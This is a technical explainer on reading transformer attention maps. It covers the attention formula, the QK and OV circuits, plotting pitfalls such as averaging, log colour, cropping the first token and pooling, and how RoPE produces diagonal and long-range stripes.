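# Visualising attention: induction heads, attention sinks, massive activations and what plots cannot establish

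## What is an attention map a picture of?

An attention map is a matrix of numbers that shows how much each token of a text reads from every other token inside one component of a language model. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap, with the tokens labelling both the rows and the columns. A bright cell means that one token reads heavily from another.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most large language models today are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, a list of 512 numbers in the original design and often several thousand now. A stack of layers then updates these vectors.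 Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so every position carries a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: blocks read from it, compute something, and write the result back by addition. (Massive activations, single values thousands of times larger than the typical one, occur in this stream.)

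After the first layer, the residual stream vector at the position of "cat" already contains information that attention brought from other tokens. In a map from layer 20, the column labelled "cat" therefore stands for whatever the model now stores at that position, which may have little to do with the word "cat".

An attention block runs several attention heads in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer. Each head has its own learned matrices and produces its own map. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, studied a version of Google's BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single input gave them 144 maps. The heads in a layer do not interact with one another. The model is usually described as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each head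 adding its own contribution to the residual stream.

### The attention formula

For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream vector (after a normalisation step that rescales it) by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The results are the token's query, key and value. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) glosses the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers, and the value as the content it passes on. The head then computes

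```
A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d + M )
output = A V
```

Here Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token. The product QKᵀ, where ᵀ means that K's rows and columns are swapped, is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key. The number d is the length of a query or key vector, and M is the causal mask, which is 0 on and below the diagonal and −∞ above it. Softmax takes the exponential of every entry in a row and divides each result by their sum. Its inputs are the attention logits, its outputs are the attention weights, and the full table of weights, A, is the attention map. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form for Meta's Llama models, whose design many other open models follow.

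Dividing by √d keeps the logits from getting too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, the size in the original transformer, the raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and two scores that differ by 8 give weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that with scores this large, the softmax gradients, which drive training, would almost vanish.

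The causal mask gives the map its triangular shape. It sets every score above the diagonal to −∞, and since the exponential of −∞ is 0, those cells have weight 0. The fifth token can therefore attend only to the first five. Language models need the mask because they train by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once. Without it, position 5 could attend to token 6, the token it is meant to predict. BERT learns from context on both sides and has no causal mask, so its maps fill the whole square.

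Every row sums to one because softmax divides each exponential by the row's total. Columns need not sum to one, so a single column can have a large weight in every row that can include it. The first token can read only from itself, so the top-left cell equals 1 in every head on every text and carries no information about the head. Because the exponential of any finite number is positive, no permitted cell is exactly zero, however dark it looks on the plot.

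Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on word order, so models supply position separately. Llama rotates each query and key through angles that depend on the token's position before taking the dot products.

### One row by hand

For example, the fourth token of a text might have logits of 2, 0, 0 and 1 against the four tokens it can attend to, including itself.

| Token read from | Logit | Exponential | Weight |
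|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 12.11 | 1 |

(The rounded weights add up to 0.99.) A logit that is higher by one gives a weight about 2.7 times as large. The weights depend only on the differences between logits, so 102, 100, 100 and 101 would give exactly the same row, and a reader cannot recover the absolute level of the scores from the map. Doubling the logits to 4, 0, 0 and 2, however, sharpens the row to 0.85, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.12.

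The head now averages the values, using the row as weights. If the four value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for the fourth token is 0.61 times the first plus 0.08 times the second, and so on, or about (0.83, 0.39). Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the output cannot lie outside the region the value vectors enclose.

### The map as an operator

Doing the same for every row at once is the matrix product AV. The map is therefore more than a record of what happened in the head, since the head uses this very matrix to compute its output. *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (2026) separates the two things a head does to its input. In the notation used here, the output at position i is

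```
Yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Xⱼ W_OV
```

where Xⱼ is the vector at position j and W_OV is one fixed matrix that the head applies to every token. A mixes positions and leaves the inside of each vector alone. W_OV transforms the inside of each vector and does not mix positions.

A moving average is also a matrix that mixes neighbouring entries of a sequence, but it uses the same coefficients for every sequence, whereas a head computes its coefficients from the text. After training, W_Q and W_K stay fixed while A changes with each input. One heatmap therefore shows a head's behaviour on only one input, and a different sentence may produce a quite different picture.

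The operator view also applies beyond attention. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) treats attention heads and state-space models (which carry a fixed-size state forward from token to token instead of comparing every pair) as two ways of applying a mixing matrix to a sequence. A state-space model can run without computing its full matrix, and in the simplest kind the matrix does not depend on the text, but one can still compute and draw it. The general term "operator matrix" covers both cases.

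### Where a head reads and what it moves

Leaving position aside, the logit for tokens i and j is xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions. W_Q and W_K appear only as a product, W_QK. Similarly, W_V appears only in the product W_OV from the previous formula, where it is combined with W_O, the head's output matrix, which maps the averaged values back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues use these two products to split the head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there and how it writes the result. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), still uses this division.

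Elhage and colleagues justified treating the halves separately with a thought experiment about models that contain only attention layers. They imagined running the model once to save every head's map, then running it again with each head forced to use its saved map. If normalisation is ignored, the next-token scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This is because all the nonlinearity was in computing the maps, and only the OV circuits are left to move vectors around.

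The heatmap shows A, which the QK circuit alone determines. Reversing the sign of W_OV would leave every cell of the map unchanged, but the head would then subtract from the residual stream exactly what it used to add. Trained models seem to contain both heads that promote the tokens they attend to and heads that suppress them. Elhage and colleagues summarised the OV circuits of a one-layer model with 12 heads by their eigenvalues and found that 10 heads were significantly copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that same token. They also noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues, which may serve to delete information from the stream. Such a head would produce the same bright diagonal on a heatmap as one that reinforces the current token.

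The name "induction head" likewise covers both circuits, since an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and also copies the token it attends to. An attention map can confirm that the head attends this way, but not that it copies.

Reading the OV side is harder. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls it the opaque half of attention, because a value is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. Oskin gave a conventional 12-layer model the opening "It was the best of times, it was the", which it continued with "worst". When Oskin translated each component's contribution into vocabulary words, some feed-forward units gave sensible lists (superlatives in one, words like "hell" and "crime" in another), but the attention heads gave incoherent lists in which "worst" ranked below 44,000th place.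 This result comes from one prompt and one decoding method, and the copying heads of the one-layer model show that OV circuits are sometimes readable. Reading them still requires analysing the weights, which a heatmap of A does not show.

### Toeplitz and block-diagonal matrices

Attention maps are often described as Toeplitz or block-diagonal matrices. A Toeplitz matrix has the same value along each diagonal, so an entry depends only on its row number minus its column number. A block-diagonal matrix is zero outside square blocks along the main diagonal.

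```
Toeplitz                 Block-diagonal

0.6  0    0    0         1.0  0    0    0
0.3  0.6  0    0         0.4  0.6  0    0
0.1  0.3  0.6  0         0    0    1.0  0
0    0.1  0.3  0.6       0    0    0.3  0.7
```

At every position, the left-hand matrix takes 0.6 of the current token, 0.3 of the one before and 0.1 of the one before that. In the right-hand matrix, tokens 1 and 2 form one segment, tokens 3 and 4 form another, and nothing passes between them. *Toeplitz Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (2023) points out that 2n − 1 numbers are enough to specify an n-by-n Toeplitz matrix. A 4-by-4 Toeplitz matrix therefore needs 7 numbers instead of 16, or only 4 if everything above the diagonal is zero.

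The first two rows of the Toeplitz example sum to 0.6 and 0.9, but softmax makes every row sum to 1. Rescaling would change the first row to 1.0 and the second to 0.33 and 0.67, so the diagonals would no longer be constant. A causal attention map can therefore be only approximately Toeplitz, with the worst mismatch in the top rows. The logits on and below the diagonal do not have to sum to 1, so they can follow the pattern exactly.

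### Ablation and patching

An attention map only shows where a head attends. Researchers usually test whether the head contributes to an output by changing the head and running the model again. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the output the same head produced on a different input, and the experimenter then measures how far the prediction shifts. All three methods also work on other components of the model.

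In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn that replacing a head's output with zeros can push a model away from its normal activations, so some of the damage may come from the unnatural input to later layers. The head can also look less important than it was, because later components sometimes compensate for its absence.

### A visual key

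The shapes below recur across models. Each description is for a causal map, where rows are the attending tokens and columns are the tokens they attend to.

| Shape | Bright cells | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Row i, column i | Each token reads from its own position |
| Offset diagonal (slash pattern) | Row i, column i − k | Each token reads from the token k places back; with k = 1 the head is a previous-token head |
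| Vertical line | One column, in many rows | Many tokens read from the same token; if they do so whatever that token means, it is an attention sink |
| Block | Small triangles along the diagonal (full squares if there is no mask) | Tokens read within their own segment |
| Diffuse triangle | Every permitted cell, at about 1/i in row i | Each token takes an even average of the text so far |

A diffuse triangle fades towards the bottom, because row 10 spreads its weight over 10 cells and row 1,000 over 1,000.

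Authors draw the boundaries between patterns differently. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) counts a head as having the pattern if its average weight along one line parallel to the main diagonal exceeds a chosen threshold. Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 BERT maps by eye as vertical, diagonal, vertical plus diagonal, block or heterogeneous. Their diagonal class includes attention to the previous and the following token, which the table above counts as offset. They then trained a small image classifier on the labels to estimate how common each class was. The heterogeneous class, which held every map without a distinct structure, made up between 32% and 61% of the maps depending on the task, so a table like the one above leaves out a large share of BERT's maps.

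*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) again found vertical lines, diagonals and square structures, along with several recurring patterns that earlier work had not described. Some heads showed both vertical lines and high weights around the diagonal, which hints that one head may have more than one behaviour.

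## How are attention maps drawn, and how do drawing choices change what is seen?

The simplest way to plot attention is a heatmap of one head on one text, and researchers still work from such plots. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), for example, started its model design from a heatmap of a 27-billion-parameter model, in which neighbouring keys tended to get similar weights. But a model can have hundreds of heads (BERT-Large has 384), and other displays leave out detail to cover more heads or more texts. Even in a single heatmap, choices about averaging, colour and cropping can create or hide a pattern.

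### Lines, grids and neurons in BertViz

Attention heatmaps date from 2015, two years before the transformer. In 2017 Llion Jones built a display for transformers that draws lines between tokens. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) extended it into BertViz, which has three views.

The line view prints the text twice, in two columns. Lines run from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, and a heavier line means more weight. Single links are easier to follow than on a heatmap, but a 30-token sentence already has 465 permitted links per head in a causal model, so the view suits short texts. Vig used it to look for gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After a sentence in which a doctor asks a nurse a question, one head attended strongly from "She" to "nurse" and more from "He" to "doctor". In the model's continuations,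 "She" likewise referred to the nurse and "He" to the doctor. This match is a reason to suspect the head, but showing that it caused the bias would require an ablation.

The grid view shows every head at once as a thumbnail, with layers as rows. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) noticed from this grid that many GPT-2 heads put all their attention on the first token. The thumbnails are miniature line drawings, so their shapes differ from those on a heatmap. A head that attends to the current token appears as horizontal stripes instead of a diagonal, and one that attends to the first token appears as a triangle instead of a vertical line.

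The neuron view shows how one row of the map is computed: the chosen token's query (64 numbers), every key, the coordinate-by-coordinate products of the query with each key, the sums of those products, and the weights after softmax. In one GPT-2 head whose attention weakened with distance, Vig saw that the queries were nearly identical for every token except the first, so the content of the text seemed to matter little. A few of the 64 coordinates produced most of the weakening.

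None of these views shows the value vectors, so they leave out what a head copies. Some later methods weight the map by the size of those vectors. BertViz is seven years old, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still names it as a tool for drawing many heads.

### Queries and keys in one space: AttentionViz

BertViz shows one input at a time. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, drew each head as a cloud of about 10,000 points taken from 200 sentences, with one point for each token's query and one for its key. They wanted queries to lie close to the keys they attend to, and made two adjustments that leave every attention weight unchanged:

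- They added the same vector v to all keys. This adds q·v to every logit in the row of query q, and softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row.
- They multiplied all queries by a number c and all keys by 1/c, which leaves the dot products as they were.

After this, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher dot products. An algorithm such as t-SNE or UMAP then projects the points into two or three dimensions, keeping neighbours together where possible.

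Some BERT heads appeared as spirals. In one, position in the sentence increased from the outside of the spiral to the inside, and line drawings of single sentences confirmed that tokens attended to the next token. However, flattening distorts distances, and one researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The cloud also mixes sentences, so a query can lie beside a key from another sentence, which it could not have attended to.

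### Sorting millions of maps: AP-MAE

People cannot look through millions of maps, so *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* uses an image model, AP-MAE (attention pattern masked autoencoder). The researchers trained it on 72 million maps from three sizes of StarCoder2, an open family of code models, recorded while the models completed Java files. Each map covered 256 tokens and came from a correct completion. AP-MAE divides a map into patches of 32 by 32 cells, half of which are hidden, and learns to fill in the hidden ones. In doing so, it learns to summarise a map in 512 numbers, which the researchers used to compare maps. An AP-MAE trained on one size of StarCoder2 also reconstructed maps from the other sizes, with somewhat larger errors.

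The researchers next collected maps on 11 tasks, such as predicting an identifier, an operator or a line ending, with 10,000 inputs per task. They clustered the maps of each head separately, for up to 1,920 heads with about 110,000 maps each. The clustering grouped maps by general shape and not exact position, so maps with diagonal lines in different places were in the same cluster, but it separated similar square structures of different sizes. Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model had only a few clusters, while many in the 7-billion model had a wide variety.

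In a control task that used random tokens as input, few clear structures remained and the squares disappeared. The squares may therefore reflect something about real code, although the researchers judged the maps by eye.

They also tested whether a classifier could predict from the cluster of every head whether a completion was correct. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 55% and 60% on identifiers and string literals, and just over 70% on line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. The shapes of the maps therefore carry some information about errors, but not much on most tasks.

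Finally, the researchers zeroed the heads that the classifier relied on most. On line endings, this gave the largest model up to 271 more correct answers in 2,000 cases (13.6%). The set was built so that half the cases were the model's mistakes, so the gain on ordinary code would depend on how often the model errs there. Zeroing too many heads (between 100 and 400, depending on the model and task) made every correct answer wrong.

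### Logits or weights

A heatmap can show logits or weights. Writing s for the logits, the two are related by

```
log Aᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − log Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)
```

The last term is the same for every cell in row i, so a map of the weights in logarithmic colour is the logit map with each row's own constant subtracted. On a logit map, a row can look brighter than its neighbours only because its constant is larger, even though its attention is no different, so cells can be safely compared only within a row.

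A plot labelled "attention score" may show either the weights after softmax or the logits. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* uses the term for the weights, but elsewhere it often means the logits.

### One head or the mean of several

Suppose that a layer has four heads. The first always attends to the token one place back, the second to the token two places back, and so on. Each has a single sharp stripe. For the fifth token, the rows are:

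| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Every head in the layer attends to exactly one token, but the mean map shows a soft band four tokens wide. Four identical heads that each spread their attention evenly over the last four tokens would give the same mean map.

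Averaging across heads also loses the link between where each head attends and what it copies. Each head has its own W_OV, so the mean map does not in general determine the layer's output.

Many displays still average attention over heads because the result is easier to read. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) describes a tool for video models that opens with an average over every head and layer and shows individual heads further down. Attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers to estimate how information flows through a model, also starts from maps averaged over heads.

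### One text or the mean of many

Averaging attention maps over many texts preserves patterns that depend on position but blurs those that depend on content. If a head links a pronoun to its noun with a weight of 0.9, but in a different cell in each of 500 texts, each link adds only 0.0018 to its cell in the average. A stripe showing attention to the previous token remains visible because it falls in the same cells in every text. A map of one text avoids this blurring but may not be typical of the head, since *AnchorAttention* (2025) shows a single head producing different patterns on different inputs.

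Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much each head's attention map varies from text to text. Their variability score takes the absolute difference between each weight and the average weight in that cell, adds up these differences over all texts, and divides by twice the total attention. It runs from 0 (the same map every time) to 1. A previous-token head in GPT-2 scored 0.004, so its average map fairly represents its attention on nearly any text. The average map of a high-scoring head may not resemble its map on any single text.

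### Linear or logarithmic colour

A few cells usually hold most of the attention, so nearly everything else looks black on a linear colour scale. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* prints the same StarCoder2 map twice, once with linear colour from 0 to 1 and once with logarithmic colour from 0.000001 to 1. Much of the structure is visible only in the logarithmic version. The paper's model, AP-MAE, also failed to learn from the maps until the researchers took logarithms of the attention values.

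But logarithmic colour makes tiny weights look important. On that scale, a weight of 0.001 gets the colour halfway between the darkest and the brightest.

This matters for the long-range stripes in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. In prompts of 6,000 tokens, a stripe at an offset above 1,000 tokens holds on average only about 0.001 of each token's attention. The stripe is real, because that is roughly three times the 0.00036 or so that a head would put there if it spread its attention evenly. But short-range stripes in the same models hold at least 0.1, about a hundred times as much.

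### A colour range for each map or one for all

Plotting software often scales the colours separately for each map, so the largest value in every map is the brightest. A head whose strongest weight is 0.02 then looks as sharp as one that reaches 0.9. Vig and Belinkov compared how much attention each head gives to different parts of speech and warned in their captions that the scales vary. Without that warning, a reader might assume that equal brightness in two panels means equal attention.

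In a causal map the top-left cell always equals 1, so an automatic colour range normally runs up to 1. Cropping out the first token can shrink the range to fit the remaining values, which brightens the whole map.

Readers can misjudge colours even when the colour range is fixed. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), participants rated words shaded by importance. They judged the shades against one another rather than against pure white and full red, and the length of a word influenced their ratings. Bars avoid both problems because they have a visible top and bottom and treat all words alike. But participants in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study with medical articles, found bars less helpful than coloured backgrounds, even though people read lengths more accurately than shades.

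### Keeping or cropping the first token

Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. They considered this attention uninformative and excluded it from their analysis. AttentionViz can also hide the first token, and it then rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

Cropping the first token out of an attention map and rescaling the rest can exaggerate the remaining weights. Suppose a token gives 0.97 of its attention to the first token, 0.02 to a noun and 0.01 to all other tokens combined. Without the first token, the noun's share becomes 0.02/0.03, or 67%. The cropped map then shows a strong link to the noun, although the noun's value vector has a weight of only 2% in the head's output. Cropping is reasonable for finding out which of the remaining tokens a head prefers, but the first token must be included to judge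 how much those tokens contribute to the head's output.

### Long texts on small images

For one head, the attention map of a 100,000-token text has 10 billion entries and takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Models usually don't store it. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *SeerAttention* that FlashAttention, the standard fast method, computes attention without writing out the full map. They had to modify its code to extract a reduced version.

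Drawn on 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each pixel has to stand for a square of 100 by 100 entries, 10,000 in all. The result depends on how the software reduces them to one value:

| Pattern | Mean of the square | Maximum of the square | Every 100th row and column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe one token back, weight 1 | 0.0099 on the diagonal | 1 | 0 |
| Single link, weight 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0, unless the sample happens to hit it |
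| Even attention, around row 50,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The stripe passes through 99 of the 10,000 entries in a diagonal square, so the square's mean is about 0.01. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, the stripe would be almost invisible, although the head gives all its attention to the previous token. Sampling every hundredth row and column misses the stripe completely, because the sampled row and column numbers always differ by a multiple of 100, and the stripe lies where they differ by 1.

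Maximum pooling (taking the largest value in each square) keeps both the stripe and the single link at full brightness, so one link among 10,000 entries looks as strong as a complete stripe. It also hides the exact offset, because stripes 1 and 50 tokens back would light up the same pixels. Averaging would distinguish them, because it would split the 50-token stripe evenly between the diagonal pixel and its left neighbour, at 0.005 each.

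Evidence on which method loses more comes from sparse attention, where models save time by computing only the blocks of the map that seem important. *XAttention* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging is unreliable for blocks that contain only a few vertical or slash lines. Its method estimates each block's importance by sampling along antidiagonals, from lower left to upper right, which cross both kinds of line. This method scored 88.5 on a long-text benchmark, against 81.1 for sampling along ordinary diagonals, which run parallel to slash lines and can miss them. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) reports that the maximum over a block's rows worked better than the mean.

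The advantage does not always hold. In *PSA* (2025), a method for video models, maximum pooling was slightly better for blocks of 64 or 128 tokens a side and about equal at 32. *S2O* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which most blocks contain a few active weights, so almost every block looks somewhat important. A maximum-pooled plot of such a head would be bright nearly everywhere. For a long text, it seems best to print both versions with an enlarged section of the unpooled map.

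Enlarging only part of a map can also hide patterns. *AnchorAttention* shows vertical stripes that fade out before the last rows, so a crop of the end of a text can miss them.

### Typical examples or the strongest ones

To find out what each GPT-2 attention head responds to, Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences from a set of 100,000 by the head's largest single attention weight in each sentence. In all the top sentences for one head, that weight linked an acronym to the phrase it stands for. For another head, it linked a comma to the place name before it. This ranking is a good way to form a hypothesis about a head, but it does not show what the head does on the other 99,990 or so sentences, and Vig and Belinkov found that most heads captured several types of pattern. Printing a few randomly chosen sentences next to the top ones would show how typical the top ones are.

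### What a caption must state

A reader can check a plot only if the caption gives enough detail to draw it again. For a single map, that could look like this:

> This figure shows attention weights after softmax for layer 12, head 5 of [model and version], on one 6,000-token article chosen at random from [dataset]. It includes all tokens. Rows are queries and columns are keys. Each pixel is the maximum of a 6 × 6 block of weights. The colour scale is linear from 0 to 1 in all panels.

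If the map is an average, the caption should also give the number of heads and texts averaged and a measure of how much they differ, such as the variability score. If the plot leaves out the first token, the caption should give the share of attention that token received and say whether the remaining weights were rescaled.

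## Why do diagonals, blocks and Toeplitz bands appear?

A stripe on an attention map means that a head's attention depends on distance, so the stripe must come from how the model encodes position. Blocks can have several causes, including the mask, which doesn't depend on what the model learned.

### How position enters the logits

The simplest way to encode relative position is to add a number to each logit that depends only on the lag, i − j, the number of places the key lies behind the query. These numbers form an exact Toeplitz matrix. ALiBi, for example, subtracts an amount proportional to the lag, which favours recent tokens. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, rotary position embedding (RoPE) has largely overtaken ALiBi in recent models because it does better on short contexts.

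RoPE rotates queries and keys instead of adding anything to the logits. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, so a query of 128 numbers becomes 64 arrows, each in its own plane. At position i, it rotates the ℓ-th arrow by an angle of i·θ_ℓ. The rates θ_ℓ are the same for every token but differ widely between pairs. With the original settings and 64 pairs, the fastest arrow makes a full turn about every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

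The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that this angle is φ before rotation. Turning the query by iθ and the key by jθ changes it to φ + θ(i − j). The logit is the sum over all pairs:

```
sᵢⱼ = Σ_ℓ A_ℓ · cos( θ_ℓ (i − j) + φ_ℓ )
```

Here A_ℓ is the product of the two lengths, divided by √d. Positions matter only through the lag, but A_ℓ and φ_ℓ still depend on the two tokens, so two keys at the same lag can get quite different logits. RoPE alone therefore does not produce a stripe.

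### Why some heads have a stripe

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* studies what distinguishes striped heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers ran 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and called a head slash-dominant at a given lag if its average attention weight at that lag was at least 0.1. They excluded the first four positions, which attract unusually high attention. All three models had slash-dominant heads at lags below 5.

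In these heads, the queries and keys before rotation hardly differ from token to token. To measure this, the researchers stacked a head's queries into a matrix, one row per token, and computed the share of the matrix's total squared size that lies along its strongest direction. A share of 1 would mean that every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix is rank-one. In each model, the average share among slash-dominant heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it was lower in other heads. The vectors' lengths also varied little.

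If all tokens have the same query vector and the same key vector, A_ℓ and φ_ℓ are constants. The logit then depends only on the lag, so each diagonal of the logit matrix is constant, and the brightest stripe lies at the lag where the cosines have the largest sum.

Strictly, this requires both the queries and the keys to be constant. If only the keys were constant, each row would have its own curve, and the peak could move between rows. The measurements guarantee near-rank-one structure for only one of the two, although the other also had an unusually low effective rank. The cosine formula with constant coefficients is therefore an approximation, probably more accurate for some heads than others.

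Different words produce the same query in these heads, which is surprising because the vectors that enter the heads vary a lot. The researchers explained this for the first layer only. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all make a similar angle with one axis, and W_Q and W_K mostly pick out the part along that axis. Qwen adds a fixed bias vector to every query and key, and the researchers attribute the similarity to this bias being large.

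They also replaced the prompts with 6,000 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The average weight on the stripe generally stayed about the same or rose, and most heads kept at least half of their original stripe weight. Induction heads differ because their stripes appear only where the text repeats. The researchers conclude that slash patterns are intrinsic to the architecture. The test shows that these stripes do not depend on meaningful text, but not that they are independent of training. All heads in a model use the same rotation rates and only some have stripes, so the learned weights must make the difference.

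### Fast and slow rotations

To see which rotation rates matter, the researchers divided the 64 pairs into a fast, a middle and a slow third, and left six pairs in one third unrotated. Leaving fast pairs unrotated weakened the stripes in all three models. The effect was smaller for middle pairs and smallest for slow ones. This makes sense because the pairs in Qwen's slow third take more than 50,000 tokens to make a full turn. Their cosines barely change from one lag to the next, so they cannot make attention stronger at lag 2 than at lag 3.

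*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that two heads in Gemma 7B, one in the first layer that attends to the previous token and one in the last layer that attends to the current token, rely mostly on RoPE's highest frequencies. It also proved that RoPE can make the diagonal stripes these heads produce arbitrarily sharp.

In *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that if neighbouring tokens have similar queries and similar keys, moving one step down and one step right on the map hardly changes the logit, whatever the rotation rates. They argue that diagonals can therefore form without high frequencies. In one example, a Qwen2.5 head with a strong diagonal had a self-similarity of 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys. In another, the dominant channel of the key takes over two million tokens to turn once, and the map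 still has a single diagonal.

The two findings seem compatible. Similarity explains why a bright cell continues along its diagonal, but for that diagonal to be brighter than the ones beside it, some of the cosines must also change noticeably from one lag to the next.

### Two cosines by hand

Suppose that a head has only two pairs, with constant queries and keys. Each contributes a cosine of amplitude 4. One has a period of 5 tokens, the other a period of 7, and both peak at lag 2:

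```
s(lag) = 4 cos( 2π(lag − 2)/5 ) + 4 cos( 2π(lag − 2)/7 )
```

| Lag | Logit | Weight relative to lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.014 |
| 17 | 6.5 | 0.22 |
| 22 | 6.5 | 0.22 |
| 37 | 8.0 | 1 |

A logit difference of 4.3 becomes a ratio of about 70 between the weights, so even two cosines produce a sharp stripe at lag 2. At lag 17, 15 tokens past the peak, the faster cosine has made exactly three turns and the slower one slightly more than two, so they nearly line up again. They next line up exactly at lag 37, 35 tokens past the peak.

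*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) calls it position inversion when the same query and key score higher at a larger distance than at a smaller one, as at lag 17 compared with lag 3. It calls it position aliasing when they get numerically equal scores at two distances, as at lags 2 and 37. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out that using many frequencies reduces aliasing but cannot rule it out in theory.

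The example repeats exactly because its periods are whole numbers. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rotations in conventional RoPE never repeat exactly, but they can come arbitrarily close. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with identical queries and identical keys, infinitely many lags have a logit within any chosen tolerance of the maximum. The theorem does not establish how soon these lags occur, and with 64 pairs, a close return of all of them could lie far beyond any real context. But a partial return is enough to produce a visible second stripe, as lag 17 shows.

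### Parallel and long-range stripes

Such extra stripes appear in real models. Du and colleagues averaged the maps of one first-layer head in Qwen3-8B over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. Its attention was concentrated on the previous token, but a considerable part fell on parallel lines further back, which they call "ghost" sub-diagonals.

When one pair dominates the logit, the stripes should be one period apart. To test this, Yang and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 key with a single slow dominant channel, moved that channel to faster positions and recomputed the map. The single diagonal became a set of parallel ones. By their formula, the spacing is about 10 tokens for channel 2 and 18 for channel 5. Lowering RoPE's base from 1,000,000 to 100,000 speeds up the rotation and reduces the channel 5 spacing to about 15.

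Evenly spaced lines can also come from the text. Yang and colleagues describe how code or data records with a regular layout can make the queries and keys themselves periodic. Running the head on random tokens should distinguish this cause from RoPE, because it removes the layout and leaves RoPE unchanged.

Some stripes appear at very long lags. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* searched lags from 500 to 5,000 with a threshold of 0.001, in Llama3 and Qwen2.5 only, because Gemma's context was too short. At lags under 10, almost every head would have counted as slash-dominant with such a low threshold, since language models attend a lot to nearby words. Three Qwen2.5 heads in the first three layers had stripes at lags of 937, 804 and 1,934. These stripes also persisted on random tokens, and the heads' queries or keys were again close to rank-one.

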